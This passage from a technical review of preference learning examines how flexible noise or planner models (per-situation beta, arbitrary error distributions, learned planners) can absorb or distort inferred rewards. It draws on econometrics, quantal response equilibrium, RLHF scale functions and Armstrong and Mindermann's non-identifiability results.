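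This second model attributes all differences between people to noise. When Hess and Rose let the weights themselves vary, with no separate β, the log-likelihood rose by another 931. Dividing that model's median weight on time by its median weight on cost gives about 26 kroner an hour. Nobody knows the true figure, but much of what the random β captured was probably differences in taste, and the second model's low value of time probably resulted from that. This is about the strongest evidence of absorption that real data can provide without an independent measure of what people value.

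They also fitted a version with a random β and random weights, both lognormal. Since the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, this is the same model as one with correlated weights and no random β. The log-likelihoods were −9,326.45 and −9,326.70, differing only through simulation error. Yet only the version with a random β implies that people differ enormously in how noisy they are.

Hess and Train make the argument more precise. With K features, a model with fully correlated weights has K(K − 1)/2 correlation parameters. The usual form of the "generalized multinomial logit", a popular model for estimating scale, has only one, the scale parameter, which picks up whatever correlation the data contain. For example, people who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance also tend to respond strongly to a cheap loan. A statistically significant scale parameter therefore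 doesn't prove that people differ in noise.

One weak test is to fit the model with all the correlations and check whether the one-parameter version fits significantly worse. If it doesn't, differences in noise could be the only source of the correlations, but the data may also be too sparse to reveal other sources.

The confusion does little harm when the analyst wants one person's ranking of options and has recorded the relevant features, because only the scale of her weights is in doubt. It becomes a problem when the analyst combines several people's rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that gives each annotator her own weights on a shared set of basic reward functions. If one annotator's weights are half the size of another's, she may feel half as strongly or answer less consistently. Adding the rewards without rescaling would reduce her influence in both cases.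 Rescaling everyone's weights to the same size would give a nearly indifferent person as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

Models that group people by their values have the same ambiguity. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature (corresponding to 1/β) for each value group and a reward score that depends on the group. If the network can scale its scores for one group, a change in that group's temperature can exactly cancel the effect.

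### Reversing someone's choices

Once β can be negative, the reward and the βs can also flip sign together, which is more dangerous than a change of scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proves how much the data can determine when each expert has a signed β. Suppose the comparisons link all the items together, and shared pairs of items with different rewards link all the experts. Then any two solutions that make the same predictions satisfy

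R′ = a·R + b and β′_k = β_k / a

for some constants a and b, with a not equal to zero. The constant b is harmless. Dividing every β by the largest one in absolute size leaves only a = 1 or a = −1, so the data determine everything except whether the reward is upside down.

The method's starting values determine the sign. Every expert begins with the same positive β, and the reward begins at zero for every item. The first update is therefore an ordinary fit with equal weights, and the majority determines its direction. After that, experts who agree with the reward being learned gain influence, and the βs of those who consistently disagree become negative. If training starts from a large random reward instead, the first changes in β depend on which experts happen to agree with it.

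In simulations with three reliable experts and one who systematically gives the opposite answer, the zero start found the correct sign in all 200 runs, while the random start found it in 36%. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, the zero start was wrong every time. In a larger test covering every mix of ten reliable, random and reversed experts, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, but no better than chance when the two were tied.

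When that condition holds, the benefits can be large. On a simulated robot task with one reversed expert out of four, training on the learned reward reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for the true reward. Weighting the experts equally left success near zero. No two experts in these robot experiments judged the same pair, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold, and only the shared reward network connected their answers.

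All the experts were simulated, and "reliable" meant agreeing with a reward the researchers had chosen. With real people, the method can only identify who agrees with the majority. If three annotators like long answers and a fourth sincerely prefers short ones, it will tend to give the fourth a negative β and treat each of her choices as further evidence that longer answers are better.

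## Noise that varies with the situation

The traveller's brother chose his route carefully in the morning and carelessly on the way home. State-dependent noise can represent this because it makes β a function β(s) of the situation s, whereas a single β, or one for each person, cannot. Noise of this kind is hard to filter out of the data before fitting the model. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in simulated control tasks, existing denoising algorithms have difficulty detecting errors that depend on features of the options.

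A separate β for every situation can also absorb far more reward error than a single β. The difference depends mainly on how many options people choose between.

### Counting the constraints that remain

Suppose that a person faces n situations with K actions in each, and that the analyst has enough data to know how often she takes every action. Her choices in one situation amount to K − 1 independent numbers, the log-odds of each action against some reference action c. Over all situations, her behaviour supplies n(K − 1) of them. Boltzmann choice with a separate β for each situation requires

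log [P(a | s) / P(c | s)] = β(s)·[Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)]

For given action values, the analyst can choose β(s) to match one of the log-odds in each situation. That uses up n of the numbers and leaves n(K − 2) equalities that β(s) can't help with. For any three actions a, b and c in the same situation, β(s) cancels out of the ratio:

log [P(a)/P(c)] / log [P(b)/P(c)] = [Q(a) − Q(c)] / [Q(b) − Q(c)]

If β(s) has to be positive, the person must also take actions with higher values more often.

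With ten junctions and three turnings at each, the cyclist's rides supply 20 log-odds, two per junction. After the analyst fits a separate β for each junction, ten equalities remain that the assumed reward must satisfy. With only two turnings at each junction, the rides supply ten log-odds and the ten βs use them all, so the reward only has to rank the two turnings correctly at each junction. This is why two βs were enough to hide the traveller's dislike of the dark.

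A third route might not expose the mistake either. Suppose that a lit path along the railway also leads to the station.

| The traveller's evening trips | Park | Lit path | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path saves four minutes: her choices | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| Path saves four minutes: time-only reward, β = 0.18 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Path saves one minute: her choices | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Path saves one minute: time-only reward, β = 0.20 | 42% | 30% | 28% |

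If the path is four minutes faster than the streets, it is worth 1 point to her in the evening, while the dark park is worth 0.5. Under the time-only reward, the park is worth 2 points, which wrongly ranks it above the path. Even with the best β, the extra loss is 0.067 nats per trip. With data from about 60 evenings, the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the usual 5% significance level.

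If the path saves only one minute, the time-only reward ranks the routes correctly but gets the ratio wrong. The park's advantage over the streets is really twice the path's, but the time-only reward makes it eight times as large. This much larger error worsens the fit by just 0.003 nats per trip, and the analyst would need nearly 1,400 evenings to have the same chance of noticing it. So a reward can badly violate one of the n(K − 2) equalities with little effect on the fit.

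Analysts usually fit the feature weights too, which weakens the constraint on order. Suppose people choose between two options in each of 20 situations, and the reward is a weighted sum of ten features. Unless the features line up in some special way, exactly half of all possible patterns of majority choices agree with some set of weights, and a model with a free β(s) fits each of these perfectly. With 100 situations and the same ten features, the model can perfectly fit almost none of the possible patterns.

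All this treats the action values as given. In maximum causal entropy models they also depend on the noise, because the value of reaching a later state s′ is

V(s′) = (1/β(s′))·log Σ_b exp(β(s′)·Q(s′, b))

Suppose the cyclist can either take a direct road worth 3 points or head for a junction where her two options are worth 2 points and 0. With β = 1 at the junction, its value V is 2.13, so the direct road is better. Lowering β to 0.25 raises V to 3.90, which makes the junction better. This increase makes sense if the noise is unrecorded reward, since larger random bonuses give her a better chance of finding an option she likes, but it makes little sense if the noise consists of mistakes. In that case, she would earn an average of 1.24 points at the junction with β = 0.25, compared with 1.76 with β = 1.

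The number of constraints generally stays the same, because the choices at the later junction already determine its β. But the order of the options at earlier junctions now depends on the fitted noise as well as the reward.

### How β(s) discounts contrary evidence

When all situations share the same feature weights w, β(s) also determines how much each situation influences those weights. For one-step choices with Q = w·φ, where φ lists an option's features, the gradient is

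∇_w log L = Σ_t β(s_t)·[φ(s_t, a_t) − Σ_b P(b | s_t)·φ(s_t, b)]

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the features of the chosen option minus their expected value under the model. Since β multiplies this error, a situation with a low β has little effect on the weights even when the model predicts the choice badly.

A low β(s) is reasonable if people really are careless in situation s. But when the analyst fits β(s) to the same choices as the reward, a situation can get a low β just because its choices contradict the current reward estimate. The reward weights then move towards whatever fits the other situations, which can make the contradiction worse and lower β further.

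With two options in each situation, contrary evidence can lose all its influence. If the reward ranks the more popular option higher, the best β(s) matches the choices exactly, and the loss is their entropy H(p). If the reward ranks it lower, the best β(s) that isn't negative is zero, and the loss is that of a coin flip, 0.693. Neither situation pulls on the weights any longer, because the prediction error is zero in one and β is zero in the other. Fitting the reward becomes a kind of vote. Each situation that a reward puts in the wrong order adds a penalty of

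N(s)·[0.693 − H(p)]

where N(s) is the number of choices made there. The reward with the smallest total penalty fits best, even if the sizes of its value differences are completely wrong.

For example, the neighbour who likes quiet routes usually took the longer canal path from work but the quicker street from the gym. An analyst who records only travel times has to infer from these rides whether she likes or dislikes longer rides.

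With a single β, the best reward that favours long rides beats the best one that doesn't by 3.5 nats in total. Using a separate β for each starting point widens the gap to 11 nats, which raises the likelihood ratio in favour of the wrong answer from about 34 to about 59,000. Meanwhile, the average loss falls from 0.68 to 0.62, more than 60% of the way to the true reward's 0.58.

Only the rides from the gym isolate how she feels about riding time, since both streets there are equally noisy. If the gym has its own β, the fit sets it to zero, and the model treats those rides as coin flips. The rides then no longer affect the weights, so a gradient method may never recover from an early mistake about the reward.

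Researchers can also use the discounting on purpose. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, β doesn't come from fitting the choices at all. A language model estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method converts it into

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8.

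The estimate D depends on the annotator's response as well as the question. In a famous psychology problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be the more probable answer. A low β(s) for this question would discount every answer, including the correct ones, while the method discounts only the biased ones.

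This makes β a weight on evidence rather than a description of how people choose, because the probabilities of the two choices no longer have to add up to 100%. Suppose the unbiased answer is 2 points better. With the βs above, the formula gives the unbiased answer a probability of 87% if the annotator chooses it and the biased answer 48% if she chooses that instead, for a total of 135%.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the method picked the unbiased answer more often. The researchers chose k and θ using validation questions with known correct answers, which helps keep the method from discounting choices merely because they contradict the reward. Questions about what people value have no known correct answers to use in this way.

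### Error distributions that can fit any choices

Boltzmann choice assumes a particular shape for the noise. In the economists' interpretation, the random bonuses for different options are independent draws from one distribution, and β(s) changes only its spread. An analyst who doubts that shape might estimate the whole distribution instead. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that doing so can remove every remaining constraint.

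Quantal response equilibrium is a model of noisy choice in games. Each player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action, then takes the action with the highest total. Each player knows how often the others take each action, so the expected payoffs are correct. Experimenters have found that this model often fits laboratory behaviour very well.

The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions, and any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. Whatever the payoffs are, some error distributions make that behaviour an equilibrium. They can even satisfy one of these restrictions:

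- The errors for a player's different actions are independent, though their distributions may differ.
- The errors all have the same distribution, though they may depend on one another.

The proof for two actions is short enough to illustrate with the traveller's late-night trip. She takes the streets 73% of the time, although the time-only reward puts the park 2 points ahead. No β of zero or more could match this. Now suppose that the park has no error, while the streets have an error of +3 points with probability 0.73 and −8.11 points otherwise. The average error is zero. Since 3 is more than the 2-point gap, she takes the streets whenever their error is positive, which is 73% of the time. The same method works for any other probability between 0 and 1. (Haile and colleagues replace the two exact values with narrow bell curves to get a continuous distribution.)

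Suppose instead that the errors must have identical distributions. The park's error is a random number spread evenly between −5.56 and 5.56. The streets' error is the same number plus 3, except that anything above 5.56 wraps round to the bottom of the range, so both errors have the same distribution. The streets' error is 3 points higher unless it has wrapped round, which happens 27% of the time. She therefore again takes the streets on 73% of the trips.

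Neither construction works if the errors must be independent and identically distributed. The difference between two such errors is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher payoff must be chosen at least half the time.

With more than two actions, Haile and colleagues put the actions in an arbitrary order and make each error large enough to outweigh the payoffs and all the later errors. The person then takes the first action whose error is positive, or the last action if no earlier error is positive. For the evening trip with the four-minute lit path, the path would have a positive error with probability 0.51, and the park with probability 0.62. She would take the park on 62% of the remaining 49% of trips, or about 31% overall, which matches her real choices without using the rewards.

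Haile and colleagues note that the theorem also covers one person choosing alone. They contrast it with a 1994 result by the economist Steven Berry, in which the error distribution is given and the analyst can match any choice probabilities by picking the average rewards. The analyst therefore can't learn anything about the rewards from choices in one situation without restricting the errors. More situations don't help if the error distribution can differ in each.

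| Rationality model | What choices can still contradict, for given action values |
|---|---|
| One β for all situations | n(K − 1) − 1 equalities, and the order of the actions |
| A separate β for each situation | n(K − 2) equalities, and the order of the actions |
| A separate error distribution for each situation, independent and identical across actions | The order of the actions, and some further limits |
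| The same, but only independent or only identical | Nothing |

Haile and colleagues present this as an objection to judging quantal response equilibrium by how well it fits a single game, not to the model itself. They propose tests that compare behaviour across related games. In practice, researchers almost always assumed independent, identically distributed errors of the Boltzmann type, which can rule out many patterns of behaviour.

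Sometimes, though, that assumption rules out very little. McKelvey and Palfrey, who proposed the equilibrium in 1995, studied a game with three actions for each player. One action is so unattractive that players almost never take it once β passes a certain level. That leaves one probability to explain, and a single β can match almost any value of it, as long as players choose the better of the other two actions at least as often as the worse one.

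Experimenters also typically estimated a new β for each version of a game. According to Haile and colleagues, a fixed noise distribution worked well in one set of experiments but poorly in others. Researchers who had trouble fitting asymmetric games with two actions per player tried different plausible fixes. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed giving each player a separate β. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey instead added risk aversion, which changes the reward rather than the noise.

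### Noise learned from 2,416 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) replaced these separate estimates with a neural network that calculates β from a game's payoffs. The researchers ran a much larger experiment, generating 2,416 two-player games with two actions for each player and collecting 93,460 decisions, about 39 per game. Each participant played 20 games with changing opponents and no feedback. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and participants were paid one cent per point for one randomly selected game.

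The basic model uses Boltzmann choice between expected utilities. The utility depends only on the player's own payoff, adjusted for risk aversion. The model also includes beliefs about the opponent. For example, a level-1 player assumes the opponent picks at random, and a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1.

The researchers measure each model's completeness, which is its improvement over random guessing divided by that of a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs. Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose perfectly and expect each other to, reaches 22%, or 24% in the 2024 preprint. The level-1 model with a single β and risk aversion reaches 82%. Letting the player's own β vary between games raises this to 91%. A level-2 model in which the player's belief about the opponent's noise also varies reaches 96%, and varying the depth of reasoning as well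 raises it to 97%.

The player's own noise matters most. In the level-2 model, completeness is 86% with fixed parameters. It rises to 94% when only the player's own β varies, but falls to 74% when only the belief about the opponent's β varies.

If β could take any value in each two-action game, only the model's ranking of the two options would constrain its predictions. This β has less freedom because the network must calculate it from the payoffs, even for games outside its training data. Varying β still reduced the level-1 model's average squared error from 0.0203 to 0.0128 on 500 new games with new players. This result rules out overfitting as the main explanation for the better fit, but it doesn't rule out absorption, which carries over to new games if the missing motive depends on the payoffs.

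The preprint by Zhu and colleagues includes results that allow a comparison between improving the noise and improving the utility function. For the level-1 model, the completeness scores were:

| | Same β in every game | β calculated from the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Risk aversion | 82% | 91% |

Adding one number for risk aversion to the utility function improved the predictions about as much as adding a whole neural network for β. Risk aversion added 4.5 points with a fixed β and 8.5 points with a varying one, so flexible noise did not simply absorb its omission. This is probably because risk aversion changes which option is better in some games, which a positive β can't do.

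### Hard games or a missing motive

Zhu and colleagues interpret the varying β as a measure of difficulty, since people make more mistakes in games that are harder to think through. To test this, they summarized the learned noise with an index based on features of the games, such as how many steps of reasoning a player needs and how hard the payoffs are to compare.

In the main experiment, people took longer to choose in games with a higher index (correlation 0.21). A preregistered second experiment used 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. After each choice, participants rated how certain they were that it was their best decision. The index correlated with both response time (0.23) and stated uncertainty (0.24). As in the main experiment, choices responded less sharply to differences in expected utility in games with a high index.

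This is good evidence that the learned noise is related to difficulty, because the network never saw the response times or the ratings. But the index explains only about 4 to 6% of the variation between games in either measure. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the weakness of these correlations, since each game's average comes from a few dozen people. The index also explains only a third of the variation in the learned noise.

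The features with the largest weights in the index suggest another explanation. With all features on a common scale, noise increased most with payoff inequality (a weight of 0.85), defined here as the player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's. Noise fell almost as strongly (−0.80) when an equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. The weights were smaller for the number of reasoning steps (0.38) and the difficulty of comparing payoffs (0.28).

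People who care about the other player's payoff could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a player values each of her opponent's points at 0.3 of her own and chooses with β = 0.1. In one game, her first option gives both players 10 more points than her second, and she takes it 79% of the time. In another, the first option gives her 10 more points and her opponent 10 fewer, and she takes it 67% of the time. An analyst who assumes she values only her own payoff would estimate a β of 0.13 in the first game and 0.07 in the second. She would look nearly twice as noisy when the players' interests conflict, even though her β is the same in both games.

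Zhu and colleagues say that social preferences may affect choices, and they include inequality among the candidate features partly for that reason. But none of the models they compare gives weight to the other player's payoff in the utility function.

Response times and stated uncertainty don't settle the question, because people may also hesitate when their own interests conflict with someone else's. A low β and a long pause could both result from a small difference in true value. The effect of payoff size is similarly ambiguous. Noise rose with the player's highest possible payoff (0.30) and with the variance of her payoffs (0.40), but this may be because large numbers are harder to compare or because an extra point matters less to people than the utility function assumes.

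Difficulty probably explains part of the variation in noise, since the number of reasoning steps has no obvious connection with generosity, but how much it explains is unclear. One could test this by adding a concern for the other player's payoff to the utility function and refitting the network. If β then varied considerably less, much of its original variation probably came from absorbing reward misspecification.

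None of this undermines the model's predictions, and the experimenters already knew how many cents each outcome paid. But someone trying to infer what the players want could attribute the variation in β entirely to difficulty and wrongly conclude that people care only about their own payoffs and get confused when others have something to lose.

### Scale functions in preference learning

Researchers have begun to use a learned β in reward models for language models too. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply a shared reward by a scale function, which plays the role of β:

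P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x)·[r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)]))

Here s is the prompt and a₀ and a₁ are two responses. In their application, x describes the annotator, including her age, education and country, rather than the prompt. The algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and the scale function. In the reward update, β(x) multiplies each prediction error, as in the gradient above. β(x) can also be negative.

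Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons once the algorithm has run long enough. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards. The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features.
- The true scale function is a weighted sum of known characteristics, plus a known term that isn't zero everywhere. Without that fixed term, the data couldn't separate the size of the scale from the size of the reward.
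- The prompts, responses and annotators vary enough to determine all the weights.
- The estimates of the reward and the scale don't interact too strongly.
- The algorithm starts close enough to the true weights of both.

The assumption about the reward rules out misspecification. If the features omit something that annotators care about, the guarantees no longer apply, and the confidence intervals don't account for the error.

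Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. They interpret the scale as rationality or expertise. Relative to the baseline group for each characteristic, being 55 to 64 years old raised it by 0.283, living in the United States by 0.158, and being somewhat familiar with language models by 0.203. Fluency in English raised it by only 0.009. All four effects were statistically significant.

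If the scale mainly measured how reliably people judge the responses, one might expect fluency to matter more than it does. Perhaps the shared reward is closer to what older or American annotators value, and others get a low β(x) because they disagree with it, as the sun-loving tenant did. The narrow confidence intervals (0.277 to 0.289 for the 55-to-64 group) measure sampling error, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

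*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a more general reward, xᵀΘφ(s, a), where the matrix Θ lets an annotator's characteristics x change the weight on each feature. If β(x) and r are both linear with no constant term, their product is the special case in which Θ has rank one. All annotators then make the same trade-offs between features and differ only in how strongly they respond, or in which direction. With a higher rank, their trade-offs can differ too. If the true matrix has rank two, for example because some annotators care more about warmth and others about brevity, a rank-one model has to represent part of that disagreement as a difference in scale.

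Letting the scale depend on the prompt would create further problems. Liu and colleagues point out that some of their assumptions are easier to satisfy when the annotator's characteristics are independent of the prompt and responses, and a prompt-dependent scale would break that independence. And if the reward model is flexible enough to use a different scale for each prompt, an analyst could absorb β(s) into the reward without changing any prediction.

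As long as β(s) is positive, this ambiguity doesn't change which response to a given prompt has the highest reward. It can still change how a language model behaves after training. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in the ideal solution a response's probability is proportional to

π₀(a | s)·exp(r(s, a)/τ)

Here π₀ is the original model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose annotators split 62–38 between two responses that the original model produces equally often. With β(s) = 1, the reward gap between them is 0.5. With β(s) = 0.25, it is 2. If τ = 1, the trained model gives the more popular response 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. The 88% rate is appropriate if annotators were careless about a difference that matters to them, but not if they considered the two responses almost equally good.

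## Learned models of bias and planning

A bias is more systematic than noise. A graduate student who always expects a paper to take two weeks isn't choosing at random, and no value of β describes the mistake. Researchers in both fields that Rawat and Rust survey assume that people maximize expected reward, apart from random shocks. An analyst who doubts this but doesn't know which biases people have could try to learn them by fitting both a planner and a reward to people's behaviour.

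### Every reward fits under some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse the case where the planner can be any function. They assume the analyst knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so she would learn nothing from further observation. They also assume that the person always takes the same action in the same state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces it.

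Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some compatible pair. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either. If she is perfectly rational, seeing her in enough different environments narrows down her reward, because she has to respond to each change in the way that serves it best. But an arbitrary planner takes the environment as an input, so it can return whatever she does in each one.

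Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the best achievable total reward minus what a given policy achieves. They use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about learners that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward gives it a regret at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and rewards.

The factor of one half comes from comparing a reward R with its negative. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R, so the assistant's regrets under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of these regrets must therefore be at least half that gap. Suppose the assistant only chooses the traveller's route, and one route is worth 1 point and the other −1. A wrong recommendation has a regret of 2 points. Tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 point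 whichever route is better, while favouring one route gives a higher average regret if the other is better.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any behaviour without explaining it. For example, suppose the traveller always follows the same routine, going through the park in the morning and evening and taking the streets late at night.

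| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her | What an assistant maximizing the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her behaviour whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | She has habits but no preferences | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake | Copy her, mistakes included |
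| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing | Take any route except hers |

The reversal that turns the second pair into the third works on every pair, including the true one, just as it does when β can be negative. It reverses the reward's sign and replaces the planner with one that reverses the sign again before making the same calculations.

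Opposite rewards can also fit the same action without such a contrived planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he is ahead.

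The greedy pair has a counterpart for noisy choice, in which the reward is the logarithm of the choice probabilities. With that reward and β = 1, the value of each state in a maximum causal entropy model is log Σ_a π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. Since every state has the same value, the immediate reward alone determines the planner's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalization that picks one reward from all those that fit. But if people don't choose as the model assumes, that reward may differ from their actual reward.

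### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer thought that the regret theorem added little to Everitt's, and that the important contribution was the argument that preferring simplicity doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They first show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair. Given a compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward to compute the behaviour, then use a few more lines to build a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward and returns that behaviour. If those steps add at most c to the length, some degenerate pair is at most c longer than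 the compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true pair also changes its length by at most c.

They then argue that the true pair, meaning the one that people would judge reasonable, is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. This part is a conjecture, and they give three reasons for it:

- The true pair has to specify the size of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and the pair would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
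- Judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine them.
- People have tried for a very long time to find a simple way of getting from behaviour to values, and have failed.

These are good reasons to think that the true pair is long. But the conjecture holds only if the true pair is longer than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and that program may be long too. If people's brains contained a reward and a planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might include both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, because they would have to contain it. This seems unlikely for people, whose behaviour probably doesn't come from one stored reward, but none of the three reasons rules it out.

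The argument also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, where c is small, but they rely on intuition to judge how small c must be. The reviewer objected to an earlier version of the theorem because a large constant would make it much less impressive.

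The size of c matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. If c were 20 bits, the probabilities of two pairs of "comparable complexity" could differ by a factor of about a million. In ordinary programming languages, though, the sign reversal adds almost no bits, because the programmer just writes "smallest" instead of "largest" and changes the signs of the reward's weights.

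Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a program that used the first pair in half the states and the second in the rest could still meet that requirement.

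*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, explains why this is worse than the same problem in physics. Suppose someone claims that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell this theory apart from relativity, but that wouldn't matter in practice, because both make the same predictions. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour also keep the same relative probability however much data arrives, but assistants that maximize them may do very different things. In an example from a reader's comment on the post, an AI might conclude that a coffee drinker would really prefer not to need coffee. It might also conclude that people are making a mistake by not trying heroin, since those who try it behave as though they want it.

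### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions that no observation can supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions in simulation. Their demonstrators walk around 14×14 grids with rewards, some of them negative, on seven squares and walls on up to half. At each step, a demonstrator stays put or moves in one of four directions, and a move sometimes slips sideways. The researchers simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones:

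- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and never notices distant rewards.
- The naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter expects to be tempted, so it takes a longer and more dangerous route around the small reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to squares with negative rewards.
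- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that picks its actions by Boltzmann choice, making twelve in total.

The learned planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard algorithm for calculating action values. It takes in the layout of a grid and a reward for every square, and outputs a probability for each action. The researchers can use gradient descent to adjust the network's weights, the rewards or both until the predicted actions match the demonstrator's.

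A single network must model a demonstrator's planning on every grid, on the assumption that people plan the same way for similar tasks. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah pointed out that a planner with a separate rule for every grid would technically meet this requirement too. The assumption therefore relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

The two main methods handle the impossibility theorem differently. The first trains the planner on 7,000 grids where the analyst knows the demonstrator's reward, freezes the planner, and then infers the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The second assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent in simulated grids, fits the rewards with that planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards jointly on 8,000 grids.

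For comparison, the researchers removed the rational start, or adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn instead of jointly. They also tried networks that only imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, and replaced the network with an exact planner, a smoothed version of the standard algorithm. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward the resulting policy earned as a fraction of the maximum possible.

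### Better predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method's planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Their appendix lists the two measures separately. The table shows them side by side for the optimal demonstrator and averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

| Method | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, average | Actions predicted, average |
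|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Rational start, joint training | 88.5% | 63.6% | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Rational start, alternating training | 86.2% | 62.8% | 85.0% | 60.7% |
| No rational start, joint training | 2.6% | 72.4% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| No rational start, alternating training | −4.2% | 63.0% | −3.9% | 61.0% |
| Network imitating an optimal agent | 87.3% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
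| Network imitating a Boltzmann agent | 73.9% | 59.8% | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Exact soft planner | 98.1% | 25.7% | 71.9% | 24.1% |

Joint training without the rational start made the best predictions for all twelve demonstrators. An analyst who compared methods by their accuracy in new grids would choose it each time and get a practically useless reward. Shah told Filan that the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so planning with a random reward should earn about zero.

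The inferred reward could give any square any value, so no feature was missing and the correct reward was always among the candidates. The result therefore isn't absorption as defined earlier, which requires a misspecified reward. It is arguably more worrying, because the planner's flexibility was enough to distort the inferred reward even without reward misspecification.

Joint training makes the planner and the reward predict well together, but it doesn't ensure that higher reward numbers mean better outcomes. The network could learn that people avoid squares with high numbers, or use the numbers to encode which way people turn. The detailed results hint that something like this may have happened. The inferred rewards earned 2.6%, with a standard error of 3.7, for each of the twelve demonstrators, so they apparently led an optimal planner to act the same way whichever demonstrator the network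 had learned from.

The exact planner shows the opposite combination. It earned 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator but predicted only 25.7% of the demonstrator's actions. Random guessing among the five actions would get 20% right.

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because, as Shah and colleagues note, several actions are often equally good. If the best square is up and to the right, a demonstrator may go either way first. If 60% of squares had two equally good actions and demonstrators chose between them at random, even an analyst who knew the reward and the planner perfectly would predict only 70% of moves. But ties probably don't explain the advantage of joint training without the rational start, because the method with known rewards also trained its planner on the demonstrator's own moves and so had the same chance to learn any habits in breaking ties. Ties would also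 have to be extremely common to explain the exact planner's 25.7%. A comparison by held-out likelihood, rather than accuracy, could also rank the methods differently.

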